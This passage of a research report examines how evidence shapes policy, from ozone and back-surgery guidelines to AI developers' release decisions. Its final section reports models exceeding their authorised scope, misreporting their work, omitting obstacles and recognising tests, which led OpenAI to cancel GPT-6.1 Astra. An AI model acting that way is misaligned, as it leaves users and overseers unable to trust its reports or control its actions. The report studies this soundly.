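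The protocol also gave assessments a permanent role. Expert panels report every four years, before meetings at which governments can tighten the controls. The science panel turned each proposed schedule of cuts into a curve showing roughly how much chlorine and bromine from human sources would be in the upper atmosphere. Delegates could see how long each option would keep that amount above a level the panel considered risky. A technology and economics panel advised them on which uses could do without CFCs. Delegates therefore went into the same meeting knowing what a faster schedule would achieve and whether industry could manage it. A third panel studied the effects of ozone loss on health, crops and ecosystems, but the council found no evidence that the substance of its reports ever mattered in the policy debates.

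The technology panel's methods might have ruined its credibility. Engineers from companies with the same problem, such as how to make insulating foam without CFCs, met in confidential groups and wrote reports that had no outside peer review. The organisers trusted people with overlapping expertise and competing interests to catch one another's self-serving claims. The council considers the panel a conspicuous success and says it repeatedly helped advance the technology it was assessing.

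According to Edward Parson, a policy scholar whose work the council draws on, the treaty helped create the substitutes that made it workable. The first cuts, agreed in 1987, gave companies much more reason to look for alternatives, the panel's experts spread the ones that worked, and governments could then agree to deeper cuts. So a remedy doesn't have to be ready when a finding is made, as long as somebody has the means and a reason to develop it.

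The ozone effort had other advantages, so it is hard to say how much the panels or the 1977 law achieved. Only a few large companies made CFCs, and American industry came to support international controls before governments signed the protocol. Pielke and Betsill attribute the different outcomes on ozone and acid rain to a process for linking science to decisions, which officials followed for ozone and neglected for acid rain. But controls on sulphur affected thousands of power plants and mines, and no cheap substitute for coal was available. Congress still passed a strong acid rain law, so neglecting the process deprived Congress of useful advice but did not prevent action.

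### Back surgeons against a research agency

Surgeons who operate less often have nothing to sell instead, unlike chemical companies, which can sell the replacement for CFCs. Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) in 1989 to study which treatments work and write guidelines for doctors. A team funded by the agency reviewed the research on low-back pain. It found no evidence to support spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae, and found that complications were common. The agency then drew on this work in a guideline on acute back pain.

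*The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*, in The New Republic, quotes a 2003 *Health Affairs* account of the surgeons' response. A committee of their professional society attacked the review's methods and worried that insurers or regulators would use its conclusions to limit the number of spinal fusions. One surgeon, Neil Kahanovitz, formed a lobbying group, organised letters to Congress and won over several Republican members of the House, one of whom employed one of his patients. According to Meier's *New effort reopens a medical minefield*, the device maker Medtronic sued to block the guideline and lost.

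The House rejected an amendment to abolish AHCPR's funding in 1995 but voted to cut it to $65 million. House leaders had already agreed to accept the Senate's higher figure in the final bill, so the agency was in less danger than the vote suggests. The agency reported receiving $125.3 million for 1996, down from about $162 million the year before. The surgeons had failed to suppress the guideline, but in April 1996 the agency's administrator told Congress that it would no longer develop guidelines itself. It would instead supply evidence to medical societies and health plans that wanted to write their own.

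The surgeons probably couldn't have done this alone. The agency had helped the Clinton administration with its failed health reform, and the Republicans who took control of Congress in January 1995 wanted to cut spending and saw the agency as partisan. There were also reasonable doubts about the guidelines. In 1995, primary-care doctors told the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that few of their colleagues used the earliest guidelines.

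In an earlier dispute, in 1993, eye surgeons attacked another study by a team that AHCPR had funded, on cataract operations. They never attacked the agency itself, and they stopped once they found they could use the study's data to discredit a GAO report alleging that unnecessary cataract surgery was widespread. The agency supported the same kind of research in both disputes, but the reaction was far milder from doctors who found the research useful to them. However, Democrats still controlled Congress in 1993, so eye surgeons who wanted to close the agency would have found fewer allies.

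Organised opponents can also damage the three attributes. At a hearing on the agency's budget, Representative Henry Bonilla told its administrator that many good surgeons considered the back-pain study biased, and that a perception that strong might as well be true whether or not the study was biased. By that standard, a group that dislikes a finding can make it illegitimate by complaining loudly enough. An analyst who interviewed members of Congress in 1996 might have concluded that they ignored the guideline because they doubted the science, when those doubts came partly from a campaign by people who stood to lose money.

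The agency recovered after it stopped writing guidelines. According to the agency, Congress renewed its mandate in 1999, gave it $205 million for the following year, and renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), dropping the word "policy" from its name.

### Glyphosate: can it cause cancer, and will it?

A finding is easier to oppose when another official body seems to contradict it. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Farmers around the world relied on glyphosate, which Monsanto sold as Roundup. That November the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to be a cancer hazard. In May 2016 an expert panel that the WHO runs with the United Nations' food agency found that glyphosate in food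 was unlikely to pose a cancer risk.

IARC classifies hazards, which means it assesses whether a substance can cause cancer under some circumstances and how strong the evidence for that is. Regulators mostly have to judge risk, which also depends on how much of the substance people encounter. A farm worker who sprays weedkiller every week and a shopper who eats traces of it on bread face the same hazard but very different risks, so IARC and the panel on food could both be right.

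The distinction between hazard and risk does less to explain why IARC and the European authority disagreed, because both judged the hazard. They used partly different evidence. IARC used publicly available studies, including some on the commercial mixtures that farmers spray, while the European authority assessed glyphosate itself and also used unpublished studies from manufacturers. They also disagreed about how to interpret tumours in laboratory animals. As a result, both governments that wanted to keep glyphosate on sale and campaigners who wanted it banned could cite an expert body.

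In December 2017, after long disagreement among its member states, the European Union renewed its approval of glyphosate for five years, and in 2023 it renewed it for another ten. California had added glyphosate to its list of carcinogens in July 2017, because IARC had classified it as probably carcinogenic and state law requires California to list substances with that classification. Farm groups and Monsanto then persuaded federal courts to block the warning labels that the listing would have required. California's law left it no choice about acting on IARC's finding, while European officials had to weigh that finding against a contrary one from their own authority. The legal requirement may not fully explain the different outcomes, since listing a chemical is much easier for a government than taking it away from farmers.

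Tests of AI models raise the same problem. If a model writes working attack code in a laboratory, the tester has identified a hazard, but the risk also depends on who can use the model, its safeguards, and how well potential victims have protected their systems. A developer and an outside tester can therefore accept the same result and still disagree about whether to release the model.

### Recommendations that somebody must pay for

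Most expert bodies' findings carry less legal force than IARC's do in California. The United Nations committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955, evaluates the evidence on radiation and leaves safety standards to others, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, think this separation has protected the committee's neutrality. However, it also means the committee relies on other bodies to act on its findings.

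For new medicines, by contrast, the National Health Service (NHS) in England has had a legal duty since 2002 to fund the treatments that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends in its appraisals, normally within three months. In these appraisals, NICE judges whether a treatment brings enough health for its price. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. A drug that costs £12,000 more than the existing treatment and adds half a QALY costs £24,000 per QALY gained, which is within the £20,000 to £30,000 range that NICE used for most of its history.

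NICE also publishes clinical guidelines on how to care for people with particular conditions, but these carry no such duty. Both kinds of advice come from the same institution, with much the same reputation and similar consultations, but they differ in more than legal force, so comparing what hospitals do with each would not isolate the effect of the duty. An appraisal usually concerns one drug that its manufacturer is eager to sell and patients are eager to have, and the health service can comply by paying for it. A guideline may require a hospital to hire staff, or doctors to give up a habit, and often nobody profits when it is followed. Appraisals would probably have more effect than guidelines even if neither were binding.

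Cost can also weaken a legal duty, such as the NHS's duty to pay for treatments that NICE recommends. In 2015 NICE recommended sofosbuvir, a drug that cures most people with hepatitis C and had a list price of about £35,000 for a twelve-week course. The NHS got extra time before it had to start paying, because so many people had the disease. Since 2017 it has been able to seek a delay for any new treatment that would heavily strain its budget. The duty doesn't come with extra money for each drug, so managers may have to take the money from services that NICE has never assessed.

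Giving an expert body's advice legal force also gives the people it hurts more reason to attack that body. Surgeons attacked AHCPR even though its guidelines weren't binding, because insurers might follow them. NICE has nevertheless kept its power for more than two decades. One likely reason is that the health service must fund treatments that NICE recommends. Drug companies often resent NICE's refusals, but they would lose guaranteed sales if Parliament abolished that duty. AHCPR's work on spinal fusion gave surgeons no comparable reason to defend the agency.

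## What do experiments with officials and legislators show?

The disputes over acid rain, ozone and back surgery each happened once, amid elections, lawsuits and lobbying, so nobody can be sure how much the science contributed. In an experiment, researchers can avoid this problem by giving a finding to a random half of a large group of officials. Any later difference between the halves that is too big to be chance must come from the finding or from how the researchers delivered it.

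Experiments with officials and legislators have measured whether they want research, whether it changes their beliefs, and whether they then change a policy. Other studies count the evidence cited in official documents. One of these outcomes doesn't guarantee another, since an official can click on a link to research without believing it, believe a finding without acting on it, or cite it after making a decision.

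### Interest

Brazilian mayors will give up something of value to see research results. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues recruited 764 local officials, mostly mayors, with the help of a national association of municipalities. Each official received tickets for a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could trade some for one study's findings on a programme for young children. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, by the researchers' estimate. They gave up tickets worth about 9 percent more for studies with large samples, but no more for studies from developing countries than for American ones. The tickets were the officials' own, so the experiment measures personal interest, not whether a mayor would spend the town's money on research.

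In the best-known experiment on AI, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and those sent to a control group simply described the think tank. Every email invited the legislators to a webinar on AI. The researchers measured only clicks, webinar registrations and attendance.

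*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) found that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent, compared with control emails. The researchers concluded that stories worked just as well as expert information. These are relative increases, which can sound larger than they are. If, hypothetically, 50 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, 64 would have responded to expert information and 67 to a story.

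Legislators were equally interested in ethical and economic arguments. Schiff and Schiff, describing their own work in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), add that well-resourced legislatures engaged much more than those with few staff, though the latter may need outside information more.

A click shows that an email caught someone's attention, possibly an assistant's, but not that the legislator learned anything or voted differently. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT's release, when few legislators had a settled view of AI. Early American policymaking on AI appeared bipartisan, as *How new issues become polarized* notes, but later developments have made it less clear that this will last. Legislators who now associate AI regulation with one party might react differently to the same emails.

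### Belief

After seeing a study, the Brazilian officials moved their estimate of the programme's effect about 30 percent of the way towards the study's result. About a quarter of them didn't move at all. Large studies influenced them more than small ones, but not by as much as the difference in size would justify. The Colombian study had almost 11 times as many participants as the Jamaican one, so Hjort and colleagues calculate that it should have counted almost 11 times as much relative to the officials' prior beliefs, but it counted only 1.8 times as much. The researchers can't tell whether officials trusted the large study too little or the small one too much.

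In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level government staff, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Each person assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a hypothetical programme to raise school enrolment, saw the results of two imaginary studies, and then gave new probabilities. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether the new results were better or worse than the person expected, and how precise they appeared.

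They compared the answers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining an earlier belief with new evidence. Under this rule, the new estimate equals the old one plus a fraction *k* of the gap between the old estimate and the study's result:

*k* = (variance of the earlier belief) / (variance of the earlier belief + variance of the study's result)

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study reports 5 points. If the study's standard error is also 1, *k* is one half and the new estimate should be 3.5. If the standard error is 3, *k* is one tenth and the estimate should rise only to 2.3. Participants in the experiment adjusted too little for this difference in precision. They also changed their estimates more after good news than after equally surprising bad news.

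Together, the two biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than Bayes' rule implies. They could also make that person overconfident, with a range of likely effects 31 percent too narrow. Policymakers, aid staff and researchers showed similar biases, but the policymakers began with higher expectations than the researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes.

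Hjort and colleagues found no preference for good news among Brazilian officials, but this conflicts with Vivalt and Coville's result less than it seems to. The Brazilian officials moved about 31 percent of the way towards a disappointing result and 33 percent towards a pleasing one, but given the margin of error, the true gap could be as large as 15 percentage points. The Brazilian experiment used results from real studies, while Vivalt and Coville used invented ones and could control how good or bad the news was. That makes Vivalt and Coville's experiment the better test of this bias, although only about a third of the people eligible at the workshops took part, and nobody in this part of the survey had a real decision to make.

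### Adoption

Hjort and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether telling mayors about research findings changes their towns' policies. They randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors who attended a convention in 2016 and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described trials of such letters, including one in Peru in which simple reminders raised compliance by 10 percent. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the towns to ask whether they sent reminders.

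About 32 percent of the uninvited towns used reminders. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. To calculate this, the researchers compared all the invited towns with all the uninvited ones, because the mayors who chose to attend were probably keener to begin with. Being invited raised the use of reminders by only about 4 points, and the researchers attributed that whole difference to the 38 percent of invited mayors who came.

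The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly zero to 21 points. Other results make a real effect more believable. Tax officials, who had less reason than mayors to please the researchers, reported about the same increase. Their beliefs about the letters had become more accurate too, which suggests that mayors passed the information on. The session had no effect on an unrelated policy, electronic procurement.

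It is less clear that the research itself persuaded the mayors. No group heard a recommendation to send letters without any trial results, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence added to the advice. The researchers admit this, and that they picked a policy that was cheap, easy and not obviously controversial.

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examined whether cities act on the results of their own trials. It followed up on 73 trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies psychology to public services. In a typical trial, the city sent some residents a reworded letter or email, for instance about an unpaid traffic fine, and measured whether more of them paid. The new wording raised the share of residents who did what the city wanted by an average of 1.9 percentage points,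 from a base of 15 percent.

Only 27 percent of the new messages were still in use two to six years later, and the results of the trials made surprisingly little difference:

| What the trial was like | Share of new messages adopted |
|---|---|
| Message appeared to backfire | 25% |
| Message appeared to help, but not by a statistically significant amount | 25% |
| Message helped by a statistically significant amount | 30% |
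| City already sent a similar message before the trial | 67% (14 of 21) |
| City created the message for the trial | 12% (6 of 52) |

Cities adopted the messages with the largest effects somewhat more often than those with the smallest (38 percent against 17 percent), but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance. By far the strongest predictor of adoption was whether the city had sent a similar message before the trial. This made a difference of 55 percentage points, compared with the 11 expected by the academics and trial staff whom the researchers asked to forecast the results.

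DellaVigna and colleagues explain this by inertia. If a city already sends a letter, someone has the job of sending it and can change the wording with little work, but a letter created for the trial stops unless someone decides to continue it and finds the staff. The cities would have improved their outcomes by 2.7 points on average if they had adopted every message that worked, but they achieved 0.9. Almost all of the lost benefit came from messages created for the trial.

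Nobody assigned existing and new messages at random, so the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, a city might already send letters about the problems it cares about most. But the gap was just as large when the researchers compared trials within the same city and controlled for other features of the trials. They also asked employees what would have helped them adopt messages that had worked. Having leaders make adoption a priority was among the most popular answers, and stronger evidence was among the least popular.

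### Citation in federal rulemaking

Before a US federal agency issues a binding rule, it normally publishes a draft and invites public comments, which it must consider. Companies can use this process to flood the agency with technical material that only they can supply, a tactic scholars call information capture.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information related to AI. They used language models to extract and help classify the sources each comment cited. Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources, a trade association nearly seven, and a government body, civil society group or university about nine. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

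Measured by citations, companies are not overwhelming regulators with evidence, but this measure misses some of the evidence a company can offer. A developer can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and the researchers excluded reports that commenters attached to their submissions. Trade associations, which represent many of the same companies, cited legal and government sources much more often than their members did. The researchers point out that industry can also use lobbying, congressional testimony and the media.

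They did not measure whether the citations influenced anybody, since many of the 40 proceedings hadn't led to a rule. Research on other subjects suggests caution in treating citations as a sign of influence. Tran and colleagues discuss a 2026 study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the time that agencies cited a public comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text. They often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies answer such comments to protect their rules in court while keeping their own policies, a use of evidence that is closer to symbolic than instrumental.

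Agencies sometimes borrow a commenter's words. *DOCKET* (2026) used a language model to compare 1,000 pairs of comments and rule provisions. In 14 percent of the pairs, the final rule contained specific phrasing from the comment that was not in the draft, and in another 16 percent the agency addressed the same concern in its own words. These figures probably overstate how often comments matter, because the sample included only provisions that the agency had changed or added. They also don't show whether the agency was responding to evidence, an argument or political pressure.

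Several earlier studies that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. If that also holds for AI, businesses may be among the most influential commenters even though they cite the least evidence. But large computational studies have found at best a weak link between what commenters ask for and what final rules contain. One of these, Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), covers 36 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency.

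### Citation by the two parties

Outside rulemaking, the two US parties mostly cite different research. Alexander Furnas and colleagues found in 2025 that only 5 percent of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks were cited by both sides, as Tran and colleagues report. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) put the share at 6.7 percent of nearly 200,000 papers, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in politics united in science*.

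Part of this gap would exist even if politics played no role, because the papers had roughly two citations each (about 425,000 in total), and a paper with a single citation can't have one from each party. The variation between subjects is better evidence of a political effect. Furnas told Northwestern University that the parties cite some of the same economists on taxes but share little on subjects such as race and gender. So even a good report on AI risk could lose half its audience if the subject becomes a party issue.

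State government reports on AI also use research selectively. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 reports by state AI committees with a catalogue of risks drawn from academic work. The committees gave more attention to benefits than to risks, and their discussions of risk were often cursory and only partly matched the catalogue. The comparison can't show whether the committees overlooked the research or read it and disagreed.

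### From reminder letters to frontier models

The mayors and city employees in these studies had an easy choice, because a reminder letter costs little, brings in money and harms no industry. A developer that delays a frontier model gives up revenue and may fall behind a rival, and a government that restricts one can expect the kind of organised opposition that back surgeons mounted. The studies also concern evidence that something works, which is a reason for officials to do more of it, whereas evidence that a model is dangerous is a reason for a company to stop doing something it has already paid for.

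Developers and governments may act on evidence more often than the 27 percent rate at which cities adopted cheap improvements they had tested themselves, even when action is expensive. Cities seem to have dropped many of their letters because no leader cared enough to keep them going, whereas a test showing that a model can break into banks will probably get a chief executive's attention within the day. The obstacle is then more likely to be disagreement about what to do than neglect, and the city trials provide little evidence about how people settle such disagreements.

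Existing routines probably matter for AI too, at least in part. A company that already tests every model before release has a meeting where someone must consider the result, much as a city that already sends a letter has someone who can change the wording. A government with no procedure for reviewing models would have to create one before it could respond. But while a routine for releasing models makes it easy to add a safeguard, it may make it harder to cancel the release, because everyone involved expects a launch.

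The experiments on belief may apply beyond government, since researchers showed similar biases to government staff. For an AI developer, good news is a test that finds no danger. If its managers share the bias that Vivalt and Coville found, such a result will reassure them more than an equally surprising bad result will worry them. None of these studies tested this with AI developers.

Vivalt and Coville also found that reporting sample sizes partly remedies the neglect of precision. People took more account of a result's precision when they saw the number of observations than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. A tester could therefore write that a model broke into a network in 6 of 20 attempts, instead of giving a success rate of 30 percent with an interval from 12 to 54 percent. An AI company or a government could easily test this by giving its own reviewers the same result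 in different forms. Running an experiment on the decisions themselves would be much harder, because there are thousands of Brazilian mayors but only a few companies that build frontier models.

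## When do test results change what a developer releases?

Few companies build frontier models, so the best evidence of how developers respond to a bad test result comes from individual decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on a new model, and in April 2026 it withheld a more powerful one from the public. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a release planned for the following month. These decisions came from only two companies, so they may not be typical of other developers, such as Google DeepMind.

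### Claude Opus 4: acting on doubt

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which none of its earlier models had. Its tests hadn't shown that the model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic added the safeguards because it could not "clearly rule out" such help, according to Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries—And Triggers a New AI Safety Level* (2025).

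Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards unless the company had shown that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, so an inconclusive test result was enough to require them. Anthropic wrote at the time that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards.

Under the level before ASL-3, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and guarded their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 calls for defences against sophisticated attackers other than governments. To prevent misuse, Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that block dangerous uses as they happen, though it exempts some users from the blocking. More powerful classifiers later search for jailbreaks, tricks for getting past the safeguards.

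Anthropic started building its ASL-3 safeguards when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was its latest model, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Sonnet 3.7 didn't need ASL-3, but Anthropic expected that a later model might. Opus 4's test results therefore can't explain why Anthropic built the safeguards, but they did determine which model got them first. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time and did not require ASL-3 for it, as RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* (2025) reported. Anthropic had the same competitors and the same public in mind for both models, so a wish to look responsible would not explain why it treated them differently.

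Anthropic still sold Opus 4, so it gave up much less than it would have by withholding the model. But more than a year later, it was still shipping its most capable public model with safeguards against dangerous questions about biology.

### Why "cannot rule out" triggers action sooner than "has shown"

Completing a dangerous task in a test shows that a model can do it, but failing doesn't prove that it can't. If a model fails all of 20 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To bring that limit below 1 percent, testers would need about 300 failures in a row, and the result would still apply only to that task with those tools.

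Proof of safety is therefore hard to get, and a rule that demands it will cover models that would be missed by a rule demanding proof of danger. For example, a developer might estimate the chance that a model has crossed a danger threshold at 3 percent for its first model, 20 percent for its second, 60 percent for its third and 97 percent for its fourth. If the developer acts only when it is 95 percent sure a model is dangerous, it acts on just the fourth, but if it acts unless it is 95 percent sure a model is safe, it acts on the second, third and fourth.

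Acting early is sensible when safeguards are cheap compared with the harm they might prevent. A developer that wants to minimise expected losses should adopt a safeguard when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the model is over the threshold, *H* is the harm the safeguard would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost of the safeguard. If the harm is 50 times the cost, the developer should act once *p* exceeds 2 percent. But the developer pays all of the cost, while most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on other people. A company that counted only a tenth of that harm would wait until *p* reached 20 percent. A written rule about doubt can correct for this, much as the American ozone law of 1977 made it hard for officials to do nothing about CFCs without evidence of safety.

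Developers have a stronger reason to delay a release over safety doubts when they can't undo a mistake. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a model whose weights it planned to publish, to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that the company could not take the weights back once they were out, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still add a filter later.

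The two standards can also lead to the same conclusion a few weeks apart. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had Critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By early September, the company had concluded that the model did have them.

### What false alarms cost

If Opus 4 was below the threshold, its classifiers inconvenienced people without preventing any weapon. Even when a model is dangerous, most of the requests a filter blocks may be harmless. Suppose users send a million questions about biology, 20 of them from people who want to make a weapon. A filter that catches 95 percent of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the others will stop 19 dangerous questions and about 5,000 harmless ones, some of them from students and vaccine researchers. Anthropic's exemptions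 reduce this problem for the users who get them.

Interruptions are a bigger problem when a model is doing a long job by itself. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's safeguards flag an action by GPT-6 Astra, a person using ChatGPT may have to review it, but a task sent through the company's API stops. OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever it uses tools for customers, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

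False alarms are also hard to discover. If a company adds safeguards and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked or may have been unnecessary. The company can find out only by continuing to test the model, and it has less reason to pay for those tests once the model is on sale.

Withholding a model costs the developer far more than filtering it, because the developer loses ordinary customers along with dangerous ones. By the formula above, the company should therefore require a higher probability of danger to withhold a model than to filter it. Anthropic had much firmer evidence with Claude Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.

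### Claude Mythos Preview: a product for defenders first

According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (security flaws that the software's makers don't know about) by the time the company announced the model in April 2026. This evidence is unusually easy to check, because a company that receives a report of a flaw in its own software can confirm it without trusting Anthropic's tests.

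Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, it shared the model through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, use it to find and fix flaws in important software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* points out that this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card, the document describing a model's abilities and risks, without putting the model on sale. The Responsible Scaling Policy had clearly required what Anthropic did with Opus 4, but it is less clear that any written rule required the company to withhold Mythos Preview.

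About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview at first, and Anthropic promised them $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, according to the AI vendor WaveSpeedAI. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, because a company prices its service above what it costs to run. Anthropic gave up more in revenue by not selling the model to everyone else. Many programmers would have paid for it, since it scored 93.9 percent on a well-known test of fixing software bugs, against 80.8 percent for Anthropic's previous best model.

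Sceptics can offer other reasons for the decision. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable the product is. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve a large model to millions of people, in which case it gave up little by not offering the model that widely.

Anthropic's next release suggests that a chip shortage wasn't the whole explanation. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Less than three months earlier, it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted. It kept Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for approved organisations. Anthropic describes the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as the same model with different safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How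 to Use Claude Mythos*. They differ in how they respond to someone who wants to break into a computer, and Fable declines the riskiest requests or passes them to a weaker model. Two copies of one model need much the same hardware, so a chip shortage can't explain why anyone can buy Fable but only vetted organisations can use Mythos.

Anthropic therefore withheld this class of model from general access only briefly, but it has continued to restrict the version with weaker safeguards. The company later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes access to Mythos 5.1 as still limited to a small vetted group.

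### GPT-6.1 Astra: worse behaviour from a better model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it had cancelled the October release because internal tests showed that the model did not meet the company's safety standards (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

OpenAI scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns about the model's behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope a user had authorised and how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). A model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work is especially risky as an agent,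 because its user may not find out what went wrong.

OpenAI had built a test, based on the Hugging Face breach, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target to complete it. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, the same test, even one lapse would count as a decline, so "worse than its predecessor" could describe a slight weakness or a serious one. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist, supported the decision to halt the rollout but noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the public information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

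OpenAI's framework sets its thresholds by what a model can do, so a model can satisfy them and still behave badly. The rule that mattered for GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate one on alignment, which is how reliably a model does what its developer and users intend. OpenAI had recently begun requiring models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them internally.

GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to work much better without human help than GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the cancellation the day before its annual conference for developers, the customers most likely to want such a model. The reason it gave was embarrassing, which makes it easier to believe. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI still had a strong product to sell. OpenAI also didn't abandon the whole 6.1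 generation, since its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers another model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. It scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem. According to OpenAI's own account, relayed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two weaknesses that had led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may be much more honest than the cancelled model, but if so, reporting less accurately than GPT-6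 Astra is not enough to stop a release. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes its good scores less reassuring.

### Anthropic's delay: a decision without an incident

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a slowdown that no single finding seems to explain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. It delayed this work by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei also said that Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

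*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei denied that any safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. Test results on earlier models could still have contributed, but nobody could have tested the next model because it didn't exist yet.

In August, Anthropic was still insisting that it didn't need to slow down because its safety measures were good enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its managers may have changed their minds as evidence accumulated, which would be conceptual use. They may also have responded to OpenAI's pause that month, or to public pressure as the company prepared to sell shares. There is no dated finding to compare with the decision, so even the first check, timing, can't distinguish between these explanations.

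Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both could be right, because Amodei was describing Anthropic's position against its rivals, and the forecasters were estimating when dangerous AI will exist. Other companies keep training during the delay. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research, so it may start in January with better methods and recover some of the lost time.

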